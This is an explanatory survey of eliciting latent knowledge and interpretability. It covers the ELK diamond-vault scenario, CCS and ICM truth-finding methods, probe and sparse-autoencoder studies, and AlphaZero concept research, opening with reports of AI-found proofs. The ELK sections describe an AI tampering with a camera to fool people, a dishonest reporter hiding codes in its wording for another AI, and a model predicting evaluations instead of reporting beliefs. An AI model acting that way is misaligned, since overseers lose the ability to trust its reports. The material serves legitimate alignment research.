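In autumn 2026, AI systems solved problems that no mathematician had been able to solve. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are distributed, and had been open for more than 150 years. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean rather than as an ordinary paper. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and the proof probably contains more Lean code than people have ever written.

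Within a day, volunteers had confirmed that the proof is correct. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several separately written programs then checked the proof itself, including two that have been formally proven never to accept a false proof. For this kind of problem, people can therefore know that a model has gone beyond what humans had achieved without relying on an expert's opinion.

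Alpöge did contribute to the discovery. In a letter that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says that he had Claude and himself trying to combine two ideas, and that he guided the work to the right setting. After that, Claude "far outpaced" him. He says the argument descends from one by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, which works for a simpler version of the problem. In the new proof, a long chain of constructions called theta lifts takes the place of the repeated roots in Stepanov's. Claude proposed the chain's length, a suggestion that Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

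Claude's work was superhuman, but his description shows that a number theorist can state its central idea in familiar terms. Anthropic described an earlier result by Claude, also from 2026 and in the same area of mathematics, as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. This is good evidence that a system can use human concepts without sharing human limits, which counts against the supposed trade-off between ability and shared concepts. It is weaker evidence about the concepts inside Claude, because a proof in Lean has to use or build on definitions that people have already written. Mathematicians also have yet to explain most of the 17 million lines.

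People contributed even less to another result. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values for n variables satisfies a list of conditions. Under the hypothesis, as Cook describes it in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026), the time needed in the worst case is exponential, so adding variables would keep multiplying the work by at least some fixed factor. OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which appeared the next day, presents another refutation, discovered by an internal Claude model and formalised in Lean.

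These algorithms matter for theory rather than practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method tries every possibility unless a puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. But the hypothesis was about puzzles that grow without limit, and researchers had based many other results on it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything that people can definitively test, including improving AI itself. They may be harder to apply to AI research than to mathematics, though, because a proof checker shows whether each attempted proof is valid, while a new training method has to be tested in experiments that take time and money and give noisy results.

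The mathematical results show that a system first trained to predict human text can go on to do what no person has done, so that start doesn't permanently limit it to the human level. The results don't show how far prediction alone could have taken it, because Claude and OpenAI's models had also been through later training and could make many attempts and check them.

A fairer test of pure prediction would use a base model whose training text ends on a known date. Researchers could give it the best prompts and temperature settings they can find, without any training on results, and see whether it solves problems that people or machines solved only after that date. The cutoff matters because the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is now public, and a base model trained on it will learn to predict Claude as well as people.

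## What humans would say and what the model believes

A computer can check a proof that no mathematician could have found, but most questions can't be checked this way. If a model had better information about a new disease than any doctor, people would have to rely on its answers, but a model trained on human text might write what a doctor would write. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report its knowledge when nobody can check the answer. "Knowledge" here means whatever information inside the model lets it keep predicting successfully.

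### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a vault that holds a diamond. An AI operates the vault using a *predictor*, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. Some would produce good footage by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera.

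To predict the footage correctly after such a plan, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow. So the developers add a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer, for example when a weak AI is running the vault and its tricks are obvious. They hope the reporter will still answer correctly when people can't tell.

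Two very different reporters would have the same loss in this training. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's own representation of the vault into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions. Both give the same answers because the person is right in every training case. If people mislabeled a few cases, the human simulator would do better because it would reproduce their mistakes.

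*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that a "human simulator" may be a reporter that learned to reason about the footage for itself, roughly as people do, because that was easier than learning to read a huge and unfamiliar predictor. Such a reporter gets hard questions wrong because it isn't capable enough to answer them, not because it is trying to please people, as the name can suggest.

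### How much the human simulator knows

In the first version of the argument, the human simulator copies human inference, including its oversights. Christiano and colleagues describe a way to catch this simulator. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people who watch the footage, and then supplies the correct answers. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90, and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer gives the wrong answer, that the diamond is safe, so training penalises it.

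The improved human simulator reasons as well as it can, but only within the human's model of the world, which contains the things and causes people already understand. It checks all hundred flaws, finds the trick and answers correctly. It fails only when the trick depends on something missing from that model. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an attack that corrupts the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no human knows.

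| What happens in the vault | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Simulator that copies human inference | Simulator that reasons as well as it can within the human's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A person hacks the camera through a flaw observers overlook, and takes it | Diamond | No | Yes | No |
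| An AI fools the camera using physics unknown to people, and takes it | Diamond | No | Yes | Yes |

People can correctly label the first three rows, but not the last. The improved simulator has one weakness that developers might exploit in training. Perfect inference often takes too much computation, so they could look for cases where the simulator makes mistakes while a translator reuses conclusions the predictor has already reached.

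People could also expand their own model of the world by doing science with AI assistants, which would let them label some attacks of the last kind. But a stronger AI might still know things they don't. For example, the training algorithm might discover a fact about transistors with far less computation than it would take to explain that fact to a person. Christiano and colleagues consider a more radical plan, in which people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, even if an algorithm found it. But that model might contain no variable for "diamond", and people would again have to search for a translation.

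In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which produced the report, offered prizes for better training methods. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but it had a counterexample for each of the main families of ideas. The direct translator gives different answers for a real diamond and a perfect fake, while the human simulator gives the same answer for both, so one family of proposals rewards reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. But a human simulator could earn the same reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would consider. Other proposals reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI, but a dishonest reporter could help by hiding a code in its choice of words. The Center was looking for methods that work in the worst case, so these counterexamples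 show how a method could fail without showing that it usually would.

A theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* generalizes this difficulty. In its main example, developers train a weather reporter on measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. They also want to know whether the sun was shining, but they have no measurement of sunshine, so their feedback can't depend on it directly. The theorem covers training that evaluates an AI only by its behaviour and doesn't favour one equally capable AI over another. Such training may produce an AI that predicts the result of the evaluation instead of reporting its own beliefs, even if every evaluation during training is correct. The training therefore can't guarantee honesty, though honest systems might still be common. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that examine the model's internals.

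### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced one such method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and uses neither human labels nor the model's own answers.

The method takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". It runs both versions through the language model and records the activations. It then subtracts the average activations for all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that the final word itself gives less away. Finally, it trains a *probe*, a small classifier that turns the activations for each version into a probability that the version is true. If p⁺ is the probability for "Yes" and p⁻ the probability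 for "No", the penalty for one question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy that term, so the second term pushes the smaller probability towards zero. A probe that gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2 has a penalty of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. One that gives both 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25, and one that gives "Yes" 1 and "No" 0 has no penalty.

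Across ten sets of questions and five language models, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7 per cent, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the two. CCS also stayed accurate when Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This misled only one model, whose accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS's accuracy on that model went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

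The method doesn't identify which of its two groups contains the true statements, because a probe that reversed every answer would satisfy the same logical conditions. For each test, Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling scored higher, so accuracy could never fall below 50 per cent.

### One feature or two

People already knew the answers to all these test questions, so a probe for what is true would have scored about the same as a probe for what people think is true. Collin Burns recognised this, and guessed in 2022 that the models of the time might represent only something like "what a human would say is true". He expected superhuman models to represent their own belief as well, because knowing whether a text is accurate helps to predict how it continues.

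He had three worries about using CCS on such a model. First, the method might not be reliable enough, though he thought ordinary refinement could fix that. Second, the model might have superhuman beliefs but never connect them to sentences, much as a Go program evaluates positions without using language. Third, because the model would have learned to predict human text, it would also represent what a human would say, and CCS might find that representation instead of the model's beliefs.

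For the third worry, he proposed finding every feature that behaves logically, as truth does, and then choosing among them. He hoped to find only a handful but thought even a thousand would be manageable. If only two remained, one representing human opinion and the other the model's belief, hard questions could separate them. For example, on whether an untested drug will work, the human-opinion feature should stay near 50 per cent, while the model-belief feature could be at 95 per cent.

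This would work in the simplest case, but a feature can represent a confident answer that isn't the model's belief. A model trained on the writing of many overconfident commentators can represent what one of them would say about the drug. Burns himself considered a feature that represents what a deceptive AI would say, and had only a rough idea of how to exclude it.

One reader also showed that the number of candidates could be enormous. Suppose a model stores each fact along its own direction, with the fact's negation in the opposite direction. Then for every way of labeling the facts true or false, there is a probe that produces those labels and gives each negation the opposite label. Ten facts allow 1,024 such probes, and a hundred allow about 10^30. The reader doubted that models store facts this neatly, but thought they might well group them, for example into the beliefs of each political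 party.

Paul Christiano, replying to Burns, thought that the choice between labelled and unlabelled data mattered less than how simply a model represents truth. If truth is a single direction in the activations, almost any method that favours simple probes should find it. For Christiano, the main question was whether reporting the truth is simpler than using all the information in the model to give the answer that minimises loss. He thought it more likely than not that it is, at least for some time past the human level. Burns gave his own version of the hypothesis a 75 to 80 per cent chance of being true.

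In the vault example, simplicity could favour either reporter. A simulator has to reconstruct a person's reasoning, while a translator can reuse the predictor's conclusions, but translating them may be harder if the predictor's concepts are unfamiliar enough. The simulator has a further advantage with a language model, which is trained to predict what people write and so may already have computed what a human would say and stored it in a form as easy to read as its own conclusions.

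### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the logic behind CCS doesn't single out knowledge. A probe can get a penalty of zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. An animal-tracking probe would give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 when the question mentions an animal, and do the reverse otherwise. It would therefore answer yes to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?"

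The theorem shows that such probes exist in principle, not that CCS will find them in a real network. To test whether it does, Farquhar and colleagues gave language models film reviews and used CCS and two simpler methods to sort the reviews into positive and negative. All three did well. The researchers then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes had learned to detect the added word instead.

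In a more realistic test, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may not represent her opinion itself, since they could get the same result by checking whether the last word of the prompt matches the word Alice used.

That explanation doesn't work for their next experiment, in which Alice never gives an opinion on the text in question. The examples in the prompt show only that she dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting points, but nearly half classified new texts about companies as Alice would, while the rest gave the right topic. The two simpler methods mostly gave the right topic.

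Farquhar and colleagues also reject Burns's hope that only a few features will resemble truth. They argue that representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Burns expected a model to work out what a particular person thinks only when a prompt calls for it. The experiments fit both views, because Alice's opinion mattered only after the prompt introduced her. But prompts in ordinary use often mention what someone thinks.

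### Letting a model label its own data

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a second requirement, that the labels should fit together as examples of one concept. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a base model label a set of claims as true or false and searches for the labels with the highest score:

score = α · Σ log P(label | all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

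The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the others, and α sets how much this term counts. The second term stops the model from labeling contradictory answers as correct, such as two different answers to the same sum. The search starts from a few random labels, then adds or changes one at a time. It always keeps a change that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that doesn't, but less often as the search goes on. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

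| Task | Accuracy with ICM's labels | Accuracy with reference labels | Accuracy of CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (labels from individual people) | 53.0% |
| Guessing which of two bloggers is a man | 79.7% | 80.5% | Not tested |

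Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. It scored about as well overall as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code.

ICM fails if the model doesn't already treat the concept as important. When the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to pick the better poem, ICM did no better than guessing. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the work, adds that ICM can't handle long inputs, because it has to show the model many examples at once.

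The blogger task is the best evidence that such a method can draw out more than human opinion, because people guessed a blogger's gender correctly only 60 per cent of the time. But bloggers often mention their own gender, so the training text probably linked style with gender many times, even if no reader had noticed the pattern. The misconceptions task shows that ICM doesn't simply reproduce popular belief, but it can't show that ICM goes beyond informed belief, because experts have already written down the right answers.

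The score does not favor truth over a consistent human mistake, because it depends on the probabilities that a base model gives to labels, and a base model has learned to predict human text. Burns had avoided using model outputs for this reason. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a compatible explanation of why ICM and similar methods work. It defines coherent labels as those to which the pretrained model gives the highest joint probability, and argues that pretraining on a vast sample makes the model a good guide to what is likely. The model may still be wrong where people have written the same error everywhere.

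Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wide range of these methods under harder conditions, along with methods that train a probe on easy, labelled statements and are meant to work on difficult ones. In one test, the model had to choose between two solutions to a maths problem after the prompt had said that a character agreed with one of them. The methods did worse with this distraction, and the more noticeable it was, the worse they did. In another test, the task was to judge whether political statements were accurate, but most methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

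Canavan and colleagues also tested for overconfidence by mixing maths solutions with political value judgements, on which an ideal method would have been uncertain. They also tried training sets with almost no malicious computer commands, since such commands are often rare in real collections. None of the methods performed reliably on any of these challenges, and combining several methods helped only partly.

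### Do truth probes track truth or opinion?

Probes trained on correct labels avoid some of these distractions. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported directions in language models that separate true statements from false ones and carry over to new subjects. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their probes with a classifier given only the wording of the statements. Both were trained on statements comparing the sizes of two numbers, then tested on translations from Spanish. The classifier scored 49 per cent and the probes 97. The probes must therefore use something that true statements about numbers share with correct translations.

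Other transfers went badly. For the smaller of two models, a probe trained only on "larger than" statements classified 7 per cent of "smaller than" statements correctly. The larger model's probe scored 55 per cent. The smaller model's score is so far below chance that it suggests the probe had mainly learned to detect whether the first number was larger.

Everyone agrees about numbers and simple translations, so none of this separates truth from human opinion. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) comes closer by using falsehoods that people of an earlier era believed. The direction found by a probe for the era's beliefs was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's. This suggests that the model represents past opinion and truth separately, and so has more than one feature of the kind Burns described. But the truth probe was trained on statements that people today call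 true, so the results would look the same if it tracked what well-informed people now believe. According to the paper, the probe may also track how likely or coherent a statement is.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines whether probes can recover a model's "default belief" while the model plays a character who denies the facts. It defines this belief as the answer the model consistently gives as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie, and it excludes questions where that answer is wrong by the accepted standard. This is a sensible way to study lying, but it removes any question where the model's answer might be better than people's.

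*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes how a probe can go wrong even when the truth remains easy to read from the activations. If the true answer and the answer the model is supposed to give always go together in the training examples, the probe can't learn which one to track. *Not One Belief* (2026) raises a related doubt. It fits a truth probe to a model's first answer in a conversation, then applies the same probe again after the user's next message. In one model, the probe's reading moves with the answer the model ends up keeping. The user may have changed the model's belief, or the probe may have been tracking the model's answer from the start.

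### A list of answers nobody knew

A decisive test would need questions that the model can answer and people can't, together with the correct answers. To argue that a very capable model would represent what is true, even where no human knows it, Burns imagined showing it some of these:

1. Give a very capable model a prompt containing several such questions, each followed by the correct answer.
2. No human author could have written all those answers, except by luck.
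3. A good predictor will therefore expect the next answer to be correct, even if no human would give it.
4. To predict that answer, the model has to represent what is correct separately from what people think.

The evidence in such a list builds up quickly. Someone guessing on twenty yes-or-no questions has about one chance in a million of getting them all right. If a model initially put the probability that the author was superhuman and truthful at one in 10,000, twenty correct answers would raise it to about 99 per cent.

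This argument is only about what the model represents, and people would still have to find that representation. According to Leo Gao, Burns also thought that a fairly short list could distinguish truth from human opinion. But a reporter trained on the list could memorise its twenty answers as exceptions and simulate a human on everything else. Training would favour the direct translator only if translating were simpler than simulating a person and memorising those answers. If the translation is complicated, the list has to be much longer, so Christiano's question about simplicity applies here too. So does Gao's objection, because a short list can define an answer that takes an enormous amount of computation to find.

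When Gao reported the argument, one of the examples was whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove it. The hypothesis was proved in November, so if a model is trained on recent text, its training data will include the answer. A human simulator and a direct translator would then both say that the hypothesis is true, so the question can no longer distinguish them.

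The conjecture could still test models whose training text ends before the proof, but it was never a very good test. Suppose a human simulator of that period would have given "true" a probability of 90 per cent, because most mathematicians expected it. The correct answer would then provide only 0.15 bits of evidence against the simulator, compared with 1 bit from a question on which people could only guess. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which turned out to be false, might be a better test. If the same simulator would have given "false" a probability of only 10 per cent, the correct answer provides 3.3 bits.

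The model must also know the answer. When Claude couldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis, a direct translator might have had nothing better to report than the mathematicians' guess. Useful questions are therefore those whose answers the model knows and people don't, and each one stops being useful for new models once its answer becomes widely known.

In return, developers can now test part of the list in practice. Before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, nobody could be sure whether it was true. Computer-checked proofs can now supply correct answers to questions that nobody could answer until recently, and developers can keep some of those answers out of a model's training text to use as tests.

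But mathematics can catch only the weaker kind of human simulator. The Riemann hypothesis follows from definitions that mathematicians already had, so a reporter that reasoned well enough within the human's model of the world could have reached the answer. To catch that reporter, the list would need answers that depend on facts outside the human's model, like the one about transistors. People would have to confirm those answers by some method, and a reporter could learn to predict what that method would find. This is harmless for a theorem, because a good proof checker almost never accepts a false proof. To check on the diamond, people might use a second camera or have a guard look inside the vault, but a plan that fools the first camera might fool them too.

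## Looking for human concepts inside a model

A plan that fooled both the camera and the guard would still leave traces in the AI's predictor. This is one reason researchers examine a model's activations, and they often find familiar concepts there. But activations can contain information about trees that the model never uses, or that it uses only to predict when people will say "tree". To conclude that the model itself describes the world in terms of trees, researchers would have to show that it uses the concept to predict what trees do.

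### Concept probes

A concept probe tests whether researchers can read one chosen concept from a model's activations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used probes on the neural network of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. One of their concepts is the bishop pair, which a player has while both of their original bishops are on the board. A short program labels each position 1 if the player to move has the pair and 0 if not. The researchers run the positions through the network, record the activations z at one layer, and look for weights w and a constant b such that

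p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · z + b)))

is close to 1 for positions with the pair and close to 0 for the rest. A penalty on large weights keeps most of them at zero. The network itself stays the same throughout, and the researchers score the probe on positions it has not seen.

A high score proves little by itself, because some concepts, such as whether a player has both bishops, can be read directly from the board. The network's calculations can't add information about the position, but they can make it easier to extract. McGrath and colleagues therefore compared each probe with one that read the raw board and one that read the activations of an untrained network. If the trained network's activations give a better score than either, the network has learned to compute something relevant to the concept. Probes trained on random labels scored zero, so the method wasn't finding patterns where there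 were none.

### Feature dictionaries and their labels

A probe can find only a concept that someone thought to look for. Researchers who want to know what else a model represents often train a *sparse autoencoder*, which Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. It is a second network that learns to reproduce the first network's activations from a code, with a penalty for using many parts of the code at once. The result is a kind of dictionary, a long list of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and a description of each activation h as a sum of just a few of them:

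h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Most of the amounts a₁, a₂, a₃ are zero for any one activation. The list is usually longer than the number of dimensions, because models seem to store extra features by letting them overlap.

The penalty influences which features the dictionary contains. Suppose a model represents "white" as (1, 0) and "rose" as (0, 1), and adds them to get (1, 1) for a white rose. If the penalty is the sum of the amounts of each feature used, describing the white rose with both features gives a penalty of 2. Describing it with a single feature halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71), gives a penalty of only 1.41. If the text mentions white roses often enough, the dictionary may therefore include a "white rose" feature that the model doesn't have.

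This training doesn't require features to mean anything to people, so they are labeled afterward. A person or a language model looks at the passages where a feature is most active and names what they have in common. Researchers then test how well the label predicts where the feature will be active in other text. Šekrst and Geld note that this test can't distinguish a label that describes the feature from one that describes something correlated with it.

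Suppose a feature is active for any quantity that someone is about to measure again. In hospital notes that quantity is usually a temperature, so someone reading the feature's strongest examples there might label it "fever". That label would predict when the feature is active in other hospital notes, but not in a tide table. English has no everyday word for the real concept. A language model that labels features learned to write from human text, so it will also tend to choose a word people already use. A catalogue of labels can therefore make a model's concepts look more human than they are.

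### Testing whether the model uses a concept

Researchers usually test whether a model uses a feature by changing the feature and seeing what happens to the output. Šekrst and Geld describe an example from Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" became active before Claude answered "Austin". When the team suppressed that feature and activated one for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

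These features belong to an approximation of the network that may not match it exactly. But Claude itself gave the answer "Sacramento", so a badly wrong account of the feature would probably have failed the test.

The experiment is good evidence that Claude uses the feature as a step towards its answer. It can't show whether the feature represents the geography of Texas or what people say about it, because people are right on this question. Researchers need cases where people are wrong to tell the two apart.

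### A worked test: phone masts disguised as pines

Suppose a language model was trained on the files of a large park. Each file covers one object and contains, in order, its purchase record, a description of how it looks, visitors' comments and the groundskeeper's log. Most objects are pines or lamp posts, but a few are phone masts disguised as pines. Each object's type is listed in its purchase record, but visitors never see these records and always take the masts for trees.

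A researcher trains a "tree" probe on the pines and lamp posts, using the activations just before the comments begin. It is right 99 per cent of the time, so the information is present. But visitors are right about every pine and lamp post too. Let t be 1 if an object is a tree and 0 if it isn't, and let b be 1 if visitors believe it is a tree and 0 if they don't. If the model represents both, the probe could be reading any mixture of them:

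score = m · b + (1 − m) · t

Every pine scores 1 and every lamp post scores 0, whatever the value of m. A disguised mast has b = 1 and t = 0, so its score is m. If the masts' average score is 0.9, the probe mostly tracks what visitors believe.

The researcher then gives the model the file of a real pine and reduces the model's activations along the probe's direction. Before this change, the model predicts an 80 per cent chance that a visitor will mention a tree and a 90 per cent chance that the groundskeeper will sweep up cones. The table gives invented results for three possibilities.

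| Prediction after the change | The model doesn't use the direction | It uses the direction only to predict visitors | It uses the direction to represent the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visitor mentions a tree | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| The groundskeeper sweeps up cones | 90% | 90% | 5% |

The researcher can tell the last two columns apart by the cones, which fall whatever visitors think. The visitors' comments don't help, because a model that took the object for something other than a tree would also expect visitors to see no tree. As a control, the researcher should make an equally large change in a random direction, which ought to leave both predictions roughly unchanged.

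As a further check, the researcher can edit the pine's purchase record to describe a mast, without changing the pine's appearance. The reading should then fall if the direction represents what the object is, and stay the same if the direction represents what visitors believe.

Real results would probably be less clear. If the direction is a mixture, turning it down will affect both predictions. The researcher could then retrain the probe with the masts labelled as non-trees, which should bring m close to zero, and repeat the experiment. If no probe can separate masts from trees, even though the model correctly predicts no cones under a mast, the model may store the difference in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

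The test also depends on the researcher knowing about the masts. A direction would pass every part of it if it represented a well-informed park manager's conclusions. So the test can rule out a concept that only copies visitors' judgements, but not the improved human simulator, which fails only when nobody knows the answer.

### Chess concepts without people

Training any model on human text encourages it to represent what people think. If human concepts are easy to find in such a model, that may be because it was trained to predict people, and the same search might fail in a system that learned without human data. AlphaZero is a useful comparison because it was trained on no human games and was not rewarded for playing like a person.

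McGrath and colleagues searched AlphaZero for 116 concepts they coded themselves and for concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose designers wrote formulas for ideas such as king safety. They took positions from a random sample of 100,000 recorded games and repeated the search at every layer and at many points in training. Probes could read many of the concepts with high but not perfect accuracy. Most concepts became readable after about 32,000 of the million training steps, and the scores typically stopped rising about halfway through the network.

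The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the difference between the two players' counts of each type of piece. The best-fitting weights, which measure what each piece is worth, approached the values chess teachers use. Another of Stockfish's concepts, "imbalance", shows why it matters to distinguish whether a model contains a concept from whether it uses it. Probes could read imbalance from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last shared layer, and it contributed almost nothing to predicting the evaluation.

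McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that methods like theirs show "correlation and not causation". Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) went further in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. When they amplified a concept's direction inside AlphaZero, its moves fitted the concept better, which is evidence that AlphaZero uses at least some human concepts. The match was closer for simple concepts. On new positions, directions for the presence of particular pieces met the researchers' conditions 99 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for Stockfish's concepts.

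A probe's errors can also be informative. Among the worst errors of the probe for Stockfish's overall score, McGrath and colleagues found 12 positions where the probe's prediction was far too favourable to White. In all 12, Black's queen could be captured. They suggest that AlphaZero's network has to look slightly ahead, while Stockfish does this in a separate search. A probe that is nearly right may therefore have found a related concept rather than the one it was trained to predict.

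The study is strong evidence against the idea that human concepts appear only in models that predict humans. But chess is a favourable case, because its rules already divide the game into pieces and squares, whereas nothing divides a camera image into trees and shrubs. McGrath and colleagues also tested mainly for concepts that people had already written down. When they used an algorithm to find patterns without labels, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

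AlphaZero also developed differently from people, despite the concepts they shared. In the earliest recorded games, human players strongly preferred one opening move, and their choices became more varied over time, while AlphaZero began by trying everything and narrowed its choices. Separate training runs sometimes favoured different moves. In one well-known opening, two runs gave about 90 per cent of their probability to one reply, and two others gave more than 85 per cent to another that experts consider equally good.

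### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero from late in training disagreed about the best move, so that any concept involved was probably learned late. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with sequences it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a direction in its activations, using as few of them as possible, along which the preferred sequence scored at least as high as the rejected ones at every step.

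Most of the directions they found were familiar or applied to only one position, so they used two filters:

- **Can another network learn it?** An early version of AlphaZero, which agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 per cent of the examples, studied some of them. The concept passed if this improved its play on new examples more than studying random positions did. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
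- **Is it new to people?** The researchers tried to reconstruct each direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and again from patterns in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which eliminated another 27.1 per cent of those left.

Fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both.

Four of the world's top grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. Next, they saw AlphaZero's solutions, without names or explanations for the concepts, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

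| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | Solved afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 25% | 47% |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because they had few participants. Scores may also have changed because the puzzles varied in difficulty, or because the solutions encouraged the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. A control group that studied equally surprising solutions based on other concepts would have helped to separate the effect of looking for stranger moves from the effect of learning the concepts.

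One of the puzzles shows how unfamiliar the concepts are. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough that White could later sacrifice the queen and still have the better position. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but the combination went against the principles that players normally follow.

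Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people largely in which ideas it treats as relevant to a position. If so, some of these "new" concepts may be familiar ones applied where people wouldn't expect them. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't say exactly what the puzzles for a given concept have in common. The grandmasters seem to have learned something useful that neither they nor the researchers could fully describe. But the filters favoured concepts that are easy to teach, so the study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's unfamiliar knowledge people could learn.

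### Does readability rise and then fall?

Olah expected the concepts inside models to become clearer until the models reach about the human level, and less familiar after that. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* adds an earlier stage, in which models become harder to read as they grow more complex than very simple ones, such as a formula with a handful of coefficients.

The evidence for the improvement was that InceptionV1, a stronger image-recognition network, had clearer concepts than the earlier AlexNet. But both networks learned to sort photographs into categories that people chose. McGrath and colleagues point out that such human data could explain why such networks contain human concepts. The comparison therefore can't show that greater ability alone makes a model easier to interpret.

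AlphaZero provides some evidence about the later decline. As it grew stronger, its activations first matched Stockfish's formula for threats more closely and then less closely. Stockfish's measure of material, the total value of each side's pieces, also became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. These two concepts follow the pattern Olah predicted, but for many others the match levelled off. Stockfish's formula for threats is also a simplification, so a program that had a more accurate concept of threats would match it less, though a grandmaster might still recognise the program's concept immediately.

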